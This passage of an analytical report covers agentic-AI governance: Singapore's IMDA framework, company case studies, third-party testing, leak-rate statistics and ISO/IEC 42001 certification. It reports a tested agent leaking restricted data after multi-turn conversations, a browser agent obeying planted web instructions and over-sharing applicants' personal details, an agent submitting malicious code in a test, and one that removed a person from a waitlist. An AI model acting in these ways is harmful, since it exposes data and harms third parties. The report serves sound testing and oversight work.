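The company could make the job less dangerous. It could program the payment software to pay without approval only if the invoice matches an order, the amount is under $500 and the bank details are already on file, and to limit these payments to $5,000 a day. If 700 of the 960 payments qualify and average $120, they come to about $4,000 per working day, which is within the limit. The other 260 need approval, which takes less than nine hours. The agent can then wrongly pay out at most $5,000 a day without approval, and only to suppliers the company already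 knows. The finance director can decide whether to accept that residual risk.

IMDA's guidance supports both designs. It lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, but it also describes a level of oversight at which an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. A company that says it follows the framework could be using either. The example also shows that a job's tier can change. The small payments moved to a different tier because the company changed what the software would allow, and they would have to move back if someone removed the ceiling.

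### Sorting agents, tools and stages of release

Before sorting requests as Dayos does, an organisation with hundreds of agents may need to sort the agents themselves. The drug company MSD (Merck in the United States and Canada), which has 75,000 employees, assigns each agent to one of five levels of agency. The level depends on factors such as what the agent may do, what data it can access and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a light review, those in the middle need an AI impact assessment, and those at higher levels go to the company's systems architects for review and, where appropriate, testing.

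MSD doesn't consider monitoring enough for the highest levels. It won't enable them until its AI gateway, a central point that agents' traffic passes through, has software that enforces MSD's policies while agents run. This is a strong rule, but MSD was still building the software at the time of the case study, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works in practice.

Separate routes stop simple agents from waiting behind risky ones. They also give every team a reason to describe its agent as simple. MSD hasn't disclosed who assigns the level, but it should be someone other than the team that wants the quick route.

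CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, has different approval rules for different types of action. It can read files without asking, but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts only for the session. It also needs approval for network requests and shell commands, though approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project or a command. For outside tools, it follows rules that allow use, deny it or require the agent to ask first. A newly connected tool also needs an extra trust check.

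The defaults for edits and shell commands seem the wrong way round, because approval lasts longer for shell commands, which can do everything an edit can and much more. Tencent partly compensates by monitoring for suspicious variations on approved commands. For example, if a developer has approved a command that fetches a documentation page and the agent later adds an instruction to write an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can request approval again. This works only when the monitor recognises the variation. Users and organisations can also loosen the defaults for low-risk projects, which is reasonable if someone rechecks the setting when a prototype becomes a real product.

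CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, a command copies a whole database into a compressed backup file, and the explanation describes this accurately and calls it "a read-only operation". The command only reads the original database, but it also creates a second complete copy of the data, and a careful reviewer would want to know who can open that copy. The explanation also appears to come from the agent itself, so if the agent has misunderstood the command, the explanation will probably repeat the mistake. Anthropic doesn't show its agent's explanations to the Claude Code classifier for a similar reason.

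GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, introduced coding agents in phases. It released Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot to its staff in October 2025, and added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, only GovTech's own employees could use the agents, and only on low-risk systems. They also couldn't connect the agents to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking agents to tools. During this phase, GovTech set up central logging, prepared a list of approved connections and had testers attack its safeguards.

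The second phase, which was beginning in May 2026, extends the agents to developers in other agencies and then to outside contractors. It also adds connections gradually, starting with the design program Figma. GovTech found in the first phase that constant approval requests tired its developers, so it now lets them run agents in a sandbox, an isolated area where some commands need no approval because they can do little damage. Like Anthropic, GovTech replaced some human attention with a technical limit, but GovTech's limit doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

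Phased release is probably the easiest of these methods for another organisation to copy, since it needs no scoring system. Its weak point is deciding when to start the next phase. GovTech hasn't published its conditions for moving from the first phase to the second, such as a maximum number of incidents or a minimum period without one. An organisation that doesn't set such conditions in advance is likely to expand the release when users demand it.

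### Who is responsible inside the company

After limiting the risk, an organisation decides who is responsible for what. As an example that organisations can adapt, IMDA divides the duties among leaders, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users.

PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, divided responsibilities differently for a system in which three agents find material, analyse it and draft sections of internal reports. Each use case has an owner, who confirms that the business needs it and remains accountable for responsible use and proper human oversight. A technology risk team assesses the system and advises on controls. An engineering group called the AI Factory builds and monitors it, and manages updates when the underlying model changes. Subject specialists check each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it.

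The owner is a useful addition to IMDA's list because the owner answers for the whole arrangement. If a wrong figure gets into a report, the specialist who approved it, the AI Factory that chose the sources and the risk team that advised on both could each reasonably blame the others.

PwC's account leaves out who can switch the system off and who accepts the residual risk. The owner is the obvious candidate for both, but an owner who asked for the system isn't the best judge of whether it is too risky, and the risk team only advises. This gap matters little for a drafting tool if all its output goes to a specialist. For the agent that pays suppliers, the company would be wise to give someone outside the finance department the power to refuse.

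Large organisations also have to keep track of their agents. IMDA calls the uncontrolled spread of agents "agent sprawl" and recommends a central catalogue of their identities. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that GovTech is developing a register of the agents each government agency uses and the officers responsible for them. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament on 4 November: "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." A register would identify the responsible officer, but whether that officer has the time and authority to intervene depends on the agency.

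### Contracts with suppliers

Different companies may develop an agent's model, provide its platform, build its application and supply its tools. IMDA says the organisation that deploys the agent remains accountable for it, but may be unable to see how it works or what it does with data.

IMDA recommends that contracts with suppliers set out who is responsible for what, including security, performance guarantees and data protection. Customers should ask suppliers to disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data, and look for technical features such as narrow credentials, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of every tool call. If a supplier can't provide them, IMDA advises finding another solution or giving the agent less to do, for example by keeping sensitive data away from it.

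The last option is the most practical for a small company, which has little chance of renegotiating a large supplier's standard terms. PocketOS could hardly have changed its contract with Railway, but it could have kept its backups elsewhere. Even MSD, which presumably has more bargaining power, relies on containment. Many of the programs it buys now include agents, and by default MSD confines each agent to its supplier's system. It reasons that suppliers test their agents within their own products, and that actions across several products may never have been properly tested.

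### When a change should reopen the decision

An organisation approves an agent as it is at the time of review. IMDA warns that small modifications can have large effects in complicated systems, and recommends deciding in advance which events will trigger a new review. These events include technical changes, such as a new model or tool; changes in the business or its environment; unusual behaviour or worse performance; and new legal requirements.

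IMDA suggests matching the depth of the review to the change. Minor changes, such as refining a prompt, may need only a light review. Material changes, such as a new model or a different level of autonomy, may need a full one. Changes that affect high-stakes decisions may require an immediate reassessment of the risk.

Editing a prompt is a poor example of a minor change. Suppose the payments agent has instructions to ask a person whenever an invoice differs from the order, and an employee changes this to "differs by more than 5%". The edit will probably save a lot of queries, but it also lets suppliers overcharge by up to 5% without anyone noticing. For a company that spends $2 million a year with them, that could cost up to $100,000 a year. It would be safer to classify a change by what the agent can do afterwards than by the kind of text edited.

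Suppliers can also make changes that call for a review. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it changed the level of autonomy for every customer who had relied on the old default. That is a material change by IMDA's standard, so each of those customers might have needed a full review. IMDA's suggestions for contracts don't mention advance notice of changes, but without it a company may not know that a review is due. Where a supplier offers a setting that keeps the old behaviour, selecting it explicitly is a simple precaution.

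Monitoring provides the other triggers. IMDA advises organisations to set alerts for events such as unauthorised access attempts or too many repeated tool calls, and to decide beforehand how to respond to each one. A low-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one should pause the agent until a person has looked at it. If no person is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it. IMDA also recommends that nobody be able to delete records of failures, which prevents people from removing evidence that would embarrass them.

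### Preparing the people who use the agent

IMDA distinguishes people who deal with an agent, such as customers, from employees who work with one. Customers mainly need information. An organisation should tell them that they are talking to an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data and how to reach a human if something goes wrong.

Employees also need training, and the best training explains specifically where the agent fails. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, teaches recruiters that its agents may misread unusual career paths and are less reliable on candidates with little recorded history. Unlike a general reminder to check the output, this helps recruiters see which applications need closer review. Workday, which makes software for personnel and finance departments, gives users of its internal agents a factsheet that also lists what an agent cannot do, such as deciding whom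 to promote.

Ant International, a payments company, is trying out a way for employees to check an agent's procedure before any code is written. An employee describes the goal in ordinary language, the software writes out the steps and constraints, and it produces code only after the employee confirms them. A compliance officer who can't read code can therefore still object to a specific step.

IMDA adds that lost skills are also a risk to business continuity, because nobody may be left who can do the work by hand when the agent is unavailable. It recommends identifying the core skills of each job and giving people enough practice to keep them. For the company with the payments agent, that could mean having staff process one day's invoices by hand every few months, which would also show how long suppliers would wait to be paid during an outage.

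### What the case studies are worth

All 14 outside case studies describe an organisation's work from its own point of view or a partner's. Two give figures for what an agent achieved. Dayos reports savings on its licence fees, and Cyber Sierra reports that a task that took more than 100 hours now takes 15 minutes. None of the 14 gives an error rate for an agent or compares results with and without a control.

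IMDA's method of collecting cases also favours successful deployments. It invites organisations to submit examples of "responsible deployment" that demonstrate a part of the framework, and it acknowledges contributors by name. A company whose agent caused harm, for example by deleting a database, has little reason to submit its case. The cases are therefore decent evidence that companies can put these controls in place, but readers can learn little from them about how much harm the controls prevent.

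Not every case follows the advice, either. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents around the clock and gives the system as much information as possible so that it can coordinate teams. Elsewhere in the same document, IMDA recommends giving agents only the minimum data they need, but it doesn't comment on the discrepancy. Stability takes more care with its one public-facing agent by having employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent sees them. This is very safe but wouldn't work for an agent with many users.

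Much of the commentary comes from people with a connection to the framework. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* calls version 1.5 "a significant step forward" and discloses that one of the law firm's own lawyers contributed to it. Resaro, a testing company, praised the first version in the government's launch statement. In October, AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reported that Resaro, PwC Singapore and Knovel Engineering were among the first five firms accredited under a new government-backed scheme for AI testers. Knovel also appears in a case study. These connections are public and not improper, but the firms stand to gain if more companies adopt the framework.

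Dayos could provide better evidence fairly easily. It presumably still has records from its old ticketing system, which would show how often engineers' fixes failed before it introduced the agent. Comparing those failure rates with the agent's in each tier would test whether the company set the boundaries between tiers correctly.

### Critics and the government's answers

*When AI Starts Acting*, an article by the consultancy Code Partners, calls the framework "better than most" because it focuses on controlling agents rather than on high-level ethics, although the article's subtitle refers to a "governance gap". Members of Singapore's Parliament have challenged the framework more strongly, mainly because it is voluntary.

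In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the voluntary framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. In its written answer, MDDI (2026) said that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review. It named no trigger for making this compulsory, and said that agents and the appropriate safeguards were still evolving. In July, Alex Yeo asked whether the ministry would require human oversight of automated decisions that seriously affect people, such as decisions about jobs. MDDI (2026) replied that the need for regulation depends on how an organisation uses the technology, what harm it could cause and whether existing measures deal with that harm. Employers that use AI, for instance, must still comply with fair employment rules. In August, Cai Yinzhou asked what standard of care applies to organisations whose agents act without human review.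 MDDI (2026) referred to the framework, and to its July answer on whether requirements would become mandatory.

The government has a reasonable case for waiting to legislate. IMDA had to revise the framework within four months, and a law written in January would have lacked much of what IMDA added in May. Guidance can also give regulators experience before they write binding rules, as the ministry argued in July. But that experience helps only if someone records it, and a voluntary framework doesn't require companies to report how their agents perform. The government could ask companies for their agents' failure rates without making any of the controls compulsory.

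The pressure increased in the autumn, after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national healthcare database. On 7 October, senior minister of state Tan Kiat How told Parliament that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen them (Elysia Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). The minister also urged, but did not require, private companies to take "appropriate care and responsibility".

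Cai has also asked who should pay when an AI system causes serious harm even though its operator took reasonable precautions, and whether operators should be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. MDDI accepted that some risk may remain despite reasonable safeguards, and pointed to its guidelines for managing it. Cai was asking about language models in general, but the question is more pressing for agents because IMDA lets the organisation decide whether the residual risk is tolerable, even though others may suffer the harm. If the payments agent wrongly holds back a small supplier's money for a month, the supplier is harmed by a risk that only the finance director accepted.

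## Testing agents before use: trials in Singapore

A finance director who accepts a risk that others will bear should know roughly how often the agent goes wrong. Singapore's case studies included no error rates, but IMDA has also been arranging for outside specialists to test companies' AI systems. These trials have found faults, including one that let users of a property group's agent obtain data they were not authorised to see.

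### Pairing companies with testers

IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. By May they had paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists the rules. Each system had to be live or intended for live use, and the tester could not have built or deployed it. The tests had to cover the whole application, because a language model that answers well by itself can still fail once a company connects it to its own data and permissions.

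The systems came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve served employees and five served people outside the organisation. Most summarised, searched, translated or answered questions, and some carried out tasks in several steps.

Participants rarely found a ready-made set of test questions that suited their system, so they wrote their own, often with AI help. They learned to check intermediate steps as well as final answers, which the AI Verify Foundation calls necessary for agents. People could not read every result, so many participants used another language model to judge them. The foundation considers this necessary at scale, provided people check the model's verdicts against their own.

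The Global AI Assurance Sandbox has continued the pairings since July 2025. By May 2026 it had covered 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2026). That total probably includes the pilot, since the pilot's 17 pairs and the latest group's 13 add up to 30. Most of the 13 systems in the latest group were chatbots or similar tools for answering questions, and only about three were described as using agents, so there is less experience of testing agents than the total suggests.

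In October 2026, IMDA published a starter kit for testing agents. It extends the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which drew on the pilot. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the new kit covers both whether an agent reached the right outcome and how it got there, including which tools it used and whether it kept to its permissions. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent in Australia that, while booking a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. A test that checked only for a successful booking might have passed that agent.

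### Seven accounts and four kinds of data

Managers at City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property group that also owns hotels, can ask an internal agent about sales, leases and revenue. A supervising agent checks the user's role and which business domains they may see, then passes the question to a specialist agent for property, financial, commercial or hospitality data. If the user isn't allowed to see a domain, the system is supposed to block the question before retrieving any data.

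Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested the agent before launch using seven user accounts across the four domains, for a total of 28 combinations. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts, held ordinary conversations and gradually introduced indirect questions about data outside the account's domains. In IMDA's example, a property user asks about one hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. Knovel compared the replies with those an authorised account received, because testers could otherwise mistake an invented figure for a leak.

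The agent generally resisted direct attacks, such as telling it to ignore its instructions or claiming to be a security auditor. In a fresh session, it also refused an indirect request for restricted data. But it complied when testers opened another session and asked several legitimate questions before making the same request. Neither the longer conversation nor the indirect wording was enough by itself.

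Sometimes the agent confirmed or corrected restricted information that a tester supplied, which can reveal as much as a direct answer. For example, a manager who suggests $12 million and is told that the real figure is a little higher can narrow it down with more guesses.

A company that tried each forbidden question only once, in a new session, would have missed the fault. The pattern also suggests that the access check depended partly on how a model interpreted the conversation. A database that checks the user's permissions would block a forbidden question no matter how many questions came before it.

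Knovel also found problems with accuracy. When the agent was asked in different words for the average remaining lease on one property, it gave 0.02 years and 0.0177 years. These could be the same number rounded differently, and both are about a week. More seriously, the agent sometimes answered "unknown" when the database held the value, and a manager would have had no reason to doubt that answer.

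After CDL's system was repaired, Knovel repeated the tests and found the access fault gone and the numbers consistent. But the agent no longer explained how it reached its answers, which it had done properly before, because it now treated such questions as out of scope. Managers had therefore lost one way of checking a figure, and a retest limited to the original faults would not have found this.

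The work took about 240 hours of Knovel's time and 50 of CDL's, or roughly seven weeks for one person. A large property group can spare that much time, but a company the size of PocketOS would find it much harder. The tests covered about 1,000 interactions. Neither company has published how many failed, so outsiders don't know how often the agent leaked data.

### Agents that disclosed too much

The agent at CDL could disclose too much without anyone acting maliciously, and the same was true in a trial that Google ran with IMDA, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA). For about four months from August 2025, they tested computer-use agents, which operate a web browser by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing.

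According to CSA's *AI Agents* (2026), the agents checked government websites and found faults that testers had planted, such as inactive pages and filler text. They also typed safety-test prompts into chatbots. Fintech News Singapore (2026) reports that they did this with close to full accuracy, even across languages, but IMDA notes that they struggled to reproduce longer replies from screenshots. An agent can therefore take over some of a tester's typing, but its record of a long reply may omit a harmful sentence.

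In the third use, the agent helped people apply for social assistance. Testers gave it personal details that the application did not need, to see whether it would leave them out. In "a significant number of cases" it included some of them, and it only occasionally asked a person first. Suppose someone applying for help with rent has mentioned a relative's illness. The agent could complete the form accurately but also tell the agency about the illness, and the applicant could not undo that disclosure. The application would still count as a success in a test that measured only completed applications.

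In the reasoning that the testers logged at each step, the agent sometimes described the extra details as relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to include everything it had been given. IMDA suggests using such findings to write more specific instructions. The logged reasoning may not be the true cause, as with the explanation from PocketOS's agent, so any new instruction needs its own test. Having ordinary software pass the agent only the details that the form requires would be safer. That works for a box marked "monthly income", but not for one that asks applicants to describe their circumstances.

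The agent also sometimes followed instructions planted in web pages and visited web addresses that an attacker could have chosen. Software that restricts the agent to a list of permitted websites would limit this.

The published accounts give no rate, so "a significant number" could mean a tenth of the applications or most of them. In its summary, CSA praises the agent's ability to guide applicants and lists privacy as a general risk, but doesn't mention the unnecessary details. Because Google develops agents of this kind, the unflattering findings are more believable than the successes.

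### An assurance argument for the hotel figures

Results like Knovel's can form part of an assurance case. Suppose CDL's board wants to check that a user whose account covers only property cannot obtain hotel revenue data through the agent. The argument below is invented, and only the conversation tests in the last row resemble what Knovel did.

| Reason to believe the claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
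|---|---|---|---|
| The database refuses requests for hotel revenue from a property account | The permission settings, and a test in which staff send such requests directly, without the model | The agent always uses the permissions of the person asking | The agent makes even one request through a general account that can read everything |
| Hotel revenue is not stored anywhere else the agent can read for that user | A search of the property files and the agent's memory | Staff keep hotel figures out of those places | Someone saves a board paper in a property folder |
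| The user cannot calculate the figure from permitted data | A review of every report open to property accounts | The review found all the useful combinations | A report gives total group revenue and the revenue of every division except hotels |
| Long conversations do not bring the figure out | Several hundred conversations that end in indirect requests, with replies checked against the real figures | The conversations resemble what users will try, and the checkers recognise a leak | One reply states, confirms or corrects a hotel figure |

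If the first three reasons hold, the agent has no hotel figure to reveal, whatever the user types. The conversation tests check those reasons, because one real figure in a reply would prove that at least one of the three is false.

The argument is much weaker if the agent reads the database through a general account, because the claim then depends almost entirely on the conversation tests. In that case, "cannot" is too strong. CDL could tell its board only that the agent did not reveal hotel revenue in a stated number of conversations, with a given model, on given dates.

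Someone also needs to be responsible for checking each assumption. The security team can monitor which account the agent uses, but probably won't notice a board paper in the wrong folder. Whoever manages the property files has to watch for that and know that the assurance argument depends on it not happening.

### What 300 clean conversations prove

If CDL runs 300 of these conversations and none reveals a hotel figure, the true leak rate could still be above zero. If the agent leaks in a fraction *p* of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of no leaks in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the leak rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

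For 300 conversations, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. An agent that leaks in one conversation in 100 would still pass the test about one time in 20. If property users asked hotel questions 500 times a year, a 1% rate would mean about five leaks. Reducing the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 conversations without a leak, and reducing it to 0.01% takes 30,000.

Even those figures assume the trials are independent. If testers write 30 conversations and reword each one ten times, they have 300 transcripts. But if all ten versions of a conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the transcripts amount to little more than 30 independent trials, and the bound is closer to 10%.

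The person or model judging the replies can also miss leaks. If the judge recognises only 80% of them, the upper bound on the leak rate after 300 apparently clean conversations is 1.25% rather than 1%. The company can estimate how often the judge misses leaks by including replies that are known to contain them.

The bound applies only to conversations like those in the test, so it is much weaker against an attacker. CDL's agent could have passed 300 tests made up of single questions in fresh sessions and still leaked information to anyone who chatted with it first. Attackers look for approaches that testers did not try, and they can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. They can then reuse whatever worked, so the success rate of later attempts may be far above 1%.

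Testing with deliberate attacks helps, but the result covers only the kinds of attack tested. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack each of three Claude models in auto mode and failed every time, which put the upper bound on the attacks' success rate at about 0.4% for each model. A better attack could succeed much more often.

A model update weakens the bound too, because strictly speaking the new model starts with no trials. A company should therefore save its test conversations and run them again after each update. It also needs some new conversations each time, because developers may have fixed only the cases they had already seen.

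For the hotel figures, I would rather have proof that the agent always uses the asker's permissions than several thousand more clean conversations.

### Realistic tests need oversight too

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute's *Incident Report* (2026) records no evidence that the attempt caused real-world harm.

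The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, acknowledged that in several cases the margin had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance. Its general security monitoring had detected the activity only afterwards. It is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and will give agents internet access only when there is a reason to.

Many companies will want to test agents that can send email or pay suppliers, though few will test an agent's hacking skills. IMDA advises them to copy real conditions as closely as possible, while weighing realism against the danger of giving an untested agent tools that affect the real world. For the payments agent, the company could use copied invoices, invented bank accounts and an email system that delivers nothing outside the company. An employee would watch the test and be able to stop it.

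Such a copy won't reproduce everything. A real bank may return an error that the test bank never does, and the agent may respond by paying twice. The company can look for faults like this in a small live trial with a low payment limit, much as GovTech began with low-risk systems. It should treat that trial as part of testing, not as a launch, and supervise it just as closely.

### Who chooses the tester, and what the tester can see

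The pilot required an outside tester, but an outside firm can still depend on its client for future work, which gives it a reason to be lenient. In the Sandbox, the AI Verify Foundation introduces companies to testers, and they choose each other "based on commercial discussions". The company under test pays any fee. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) mentions plans to cover part of the cost, and warns that testers may use the exercise to win business, particularly if they have already done one test for free.

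The client also influences what the tester looks for. CDL chose the three risks that Knovel tested: inaccurate answers, data leakage and attacks through prompts. These were sensible choices, but a company could just as easily leave out a risk it didn't want examined. Knovel's 240 hours also included remediation work, so Knovel may have helped with some of the repairs it then checked.

Under the Sandbox's rules, the two companies keep test results confidential and publish a case study that need not include them. Companies can also decline to involve regulators. These terms probably persuade more companies to take part, since few would volunteer if every fault became public, but they also prevent outsiders from calculating how often the tested systems failed. CDL deserves some credit for letting Knovel describe a leak, since the rules did not require disclosure.

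A tester's access limits which claims the test can support. Knovel found the leak using user accounts and a connection to CDL's system. But a tester who sees only replies cannot tell whether the database blocked a request or the model happened to decline it. The tester needs the permission settings and a log of each database request to check the first row of the assurance argument.

METR has negotiated much wider access for an investigation of incidents in which a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the open internet during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. A company that hires a tester could give narrower access of the same kind by sharing the logs and settings and letting an engineer answer questions freely. I would also have the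 risk committee hire the tester and receive the full report, because the product team has an interest in launching on time.

Singapore's accreditation of testing firms, which Knovel holds, mainly assesses competence. The criteria in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* cover technical skill, track record, finances and capacity. Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said that accreditation would also let testers prove their independence, but the published criteria do not mention independence. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. AsiaOne reports that it recognises particular testing skills, so buyers have to check that a firm is accredited for the kind of test they need.

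Unlike an audit for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a test by an accredited firm examines a particular AI system. But the foundation warns that the test covers only the agreed risks and the system as it was when tested, and that the buyer is still responsible for accepting the remaining risk. It would therefore be sensible to agree in the original contract on the price of a retest after a model update.

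## ISO/IEC 42001: what a certificate shows

A company can earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without the auditor running any of its agents. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to manage its AI. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way to manage risk across a whole organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

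Organisations of any size can adopt the standard, whether they build AI or only use it. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, under the same main headings as the older standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). An annex adds 38 controls. An organisation may leave some out, but it has to list the controls it needs and justify what it includes and excludes in a statement of applicability (ISO/IEC, 2023).

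### One agent through the cycle

Suppose the company with the supplier-payments agent wants a certificate. Its payment software already limits what the agent can pay without approval. The table shows what else the company would do and the records each step would produce for an auditor.

| Step | What the company does | Document or record |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and policy | Decides which departments and AI systems to include, and sets rules for them | Scope statement, AI policy |
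| Roles | Names the agent's owner and the people who can stop it | List of responsibilities |
| Risk assessment | Identifies wrong payments as a risk and chooses the payment limits as a control | Risk assessment, treatment plan, statement of applicability |
| Impact assessment | Considers a small supplier whose money the agent wrongly holds back | AI system impact assessment |
| Competence | Trains the staff who approve larger payments | Training records |
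| Operation | Runs the agent within its limits | Approvals, event logs |
| Monitoring | Counts wrong and late payments | Monitoring results |
| Internal audit | Has someone outside the finance team check whether staff followed the rules | Internal audit report |
| Management review | Has executives consider the results and decide what to change | Minutes and decisions |
| Correction | Finds the cause of a failure and removes it | Corrective-action record |

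Suppose an employee makes the 5% edit to the agent's instructions, so that the agent no longer queries small differences between an invoice and the order. The internal auditor compares the instructions with the approved version and finds no record that anyone reviewed the change. The missing review is a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement, even if no supplier has overcharged the company yet. The company restores the old wording, finds out why one person could make the change alone, and restricts who can edit the file. Executives hear about the problem at the management review, and the outside auditor can check the correction on the next visit.

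The cycle is good at catching this sort of drift, but it is much less specific about where people should intervene. None of the 38 controls is titled "human oversight", though the guidance on responsible use suggests that people review outputs and have the authority to override them. ISMS.online's *A.9 Use of AI Systems* describes one control as requiring documented processes for using AI, including any required approvals. Another requires event logs at least while a system is in use, according to Aviso Consultancy's *AI system recording of event logs*. But the company decides which payments need approval. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) argues more generally that such frameworks don't determine where software should check an approval threshold or how it should block an unsafe tool call.

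ISO/IEC 42105, a draft that went to a ballot in November 2025, will give more detailed guidance on oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) objects that the draft assumes a self-contained system that shows separate outputs to a human reviewer, which poorly describes several agents handing work to one another. It also argues that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation, while European law addresses risk to people outside it. That is a little harsh, since ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment covering individuals and society, but the organisation still decides how much to do about the harm it finds.

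### What an auditor examines

Separate companies, not ISO or IEC, issue the certificates. Since July 2025, these companies have had their own standard to follow, ISO/IEC 42006. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, lists that standard's requirements alongside the general rules for certifying management systems.

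The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2, they interview staff, observe the work and inspect records to find out whether the system operates effectively and the company follows its own rules. If the certifier can't confirm within six months that the company has corrected a major nonconformity, the certifier must repeat stage 2 before recommending a certificate. After certification, auditors return at least once a year for shorter surveillance audits, and the company needs a full recertification audit in the third year.

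For the payments agent, an auditor might choose ten payments that needed approval, look for the approver's name on each, and check that those people had been trained. A missing name would be a finding. Amazon's outage of 5 March followed a change that skipped the formal approval process, a kind of lapse that a stage 2 audit can expose.

A full set of names is weaker evidence that oversight works than it appears to be. Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted commands, and each approval would have looked fine in an audit file. To find out whether oversight works, an auditor has to ask how reviewers respond to requests they should reject, and the company may have no record of that.

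Auditors also work from samples, and their report must include a disclaimer saying so. If a company runs 40 agents and the auditors look closely at five chosen at random, each agent has a one-in-eight chance of being examined. A sensible auditor would choose the riskiest agents first, but can do so only if the company's own inventory and risk assessment identify them correctly.

### Who may certify

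Under ISO/IEC 42006, certifiers may not consult for their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They may not perform a client's internal audits or outsource the certification audit, and the people who did the audit may not decide on the certificate. Each auditor needs at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year's experience related to AI, and 24 hours of relevant training.

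For up to two years after publication, audit leaders can count three information-security audits in place of three AI audits. Certifiers could hardly have found enough experienced leaders without this exception, but some current certificates may come from teams whose leader knows security much better than AI.

The ban on consulting in ISO/IEC 42006 removes only part of the certifier's conflict of interest, because the client still chooses and pays the certifier. A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) compared the usual system, in which factories hired their own pollution auditors, with one that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the second system were 80% less likely to report falsely that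 a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. However, the experiment did not test these changes separately, and measuring pollution is different from reviewing a management system.

National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The British body, UKAS, ran a pilot with seven certifiers and had 12 more applications in progress. BSI, one of the seven, says it was the first certifier to be accredited by both the British and Dutch bodies. Buyers should look for the accreditation body's name as well as the certifier's.

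### What the certificate covers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that a certificate shows that an organisation has an audited process for dealing with AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. The certifier must state on the certificate that the document does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. ISO/IEC (2025) treat product certification as a separate scheme, which can reuse the management certificate to avoid duplicate checks.

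Publicity can easily obscure this distinction. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) tells manufacturers that certification offers "independent assurance that their AI systems meet internationally recognised governance benchmarks". A reader could easily think this means someone has tested the systems.

A buyer who knows only that a company is certified can also misjudge which services the certificate covers. The certificate AWS announced in November 2024 covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Kiro, the agent in the December 2025 outage, launched in July 2025. The 2024 certificate therefore gave no assurance about Kiro, and the outage does not prove that the certified system failed.

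In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) tried to measure the gap between conforming to the standard and being well controlled. They split the standard into 159 audit questions and applied them to an invented fleet of autonomous vehicles. They recorded whether each answer met the requirement and separately scored how mature the practice was, for instance whether anyone monitored and improved it. Of the answers, 89.9% (about 143) conformed, but only 34.3% of those (about 49) reached the "High-assurance" category. That share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% under other definitions of the category.

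The fleet was synthetic, and the researchers designed both the company and the scale, so the numbers are not evidence of how real certified companies would score. The exercise does show that a company can pass almost everywhere and still have immature controls in most places. The researchers also applied their method to the October 2023 accident in which a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with the person still underneath. They could assign the documented problems to perception, decision-making, human supervision and governance, but they already knew what had gone wrong.

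### NIST, Berkeley and CAGE-1

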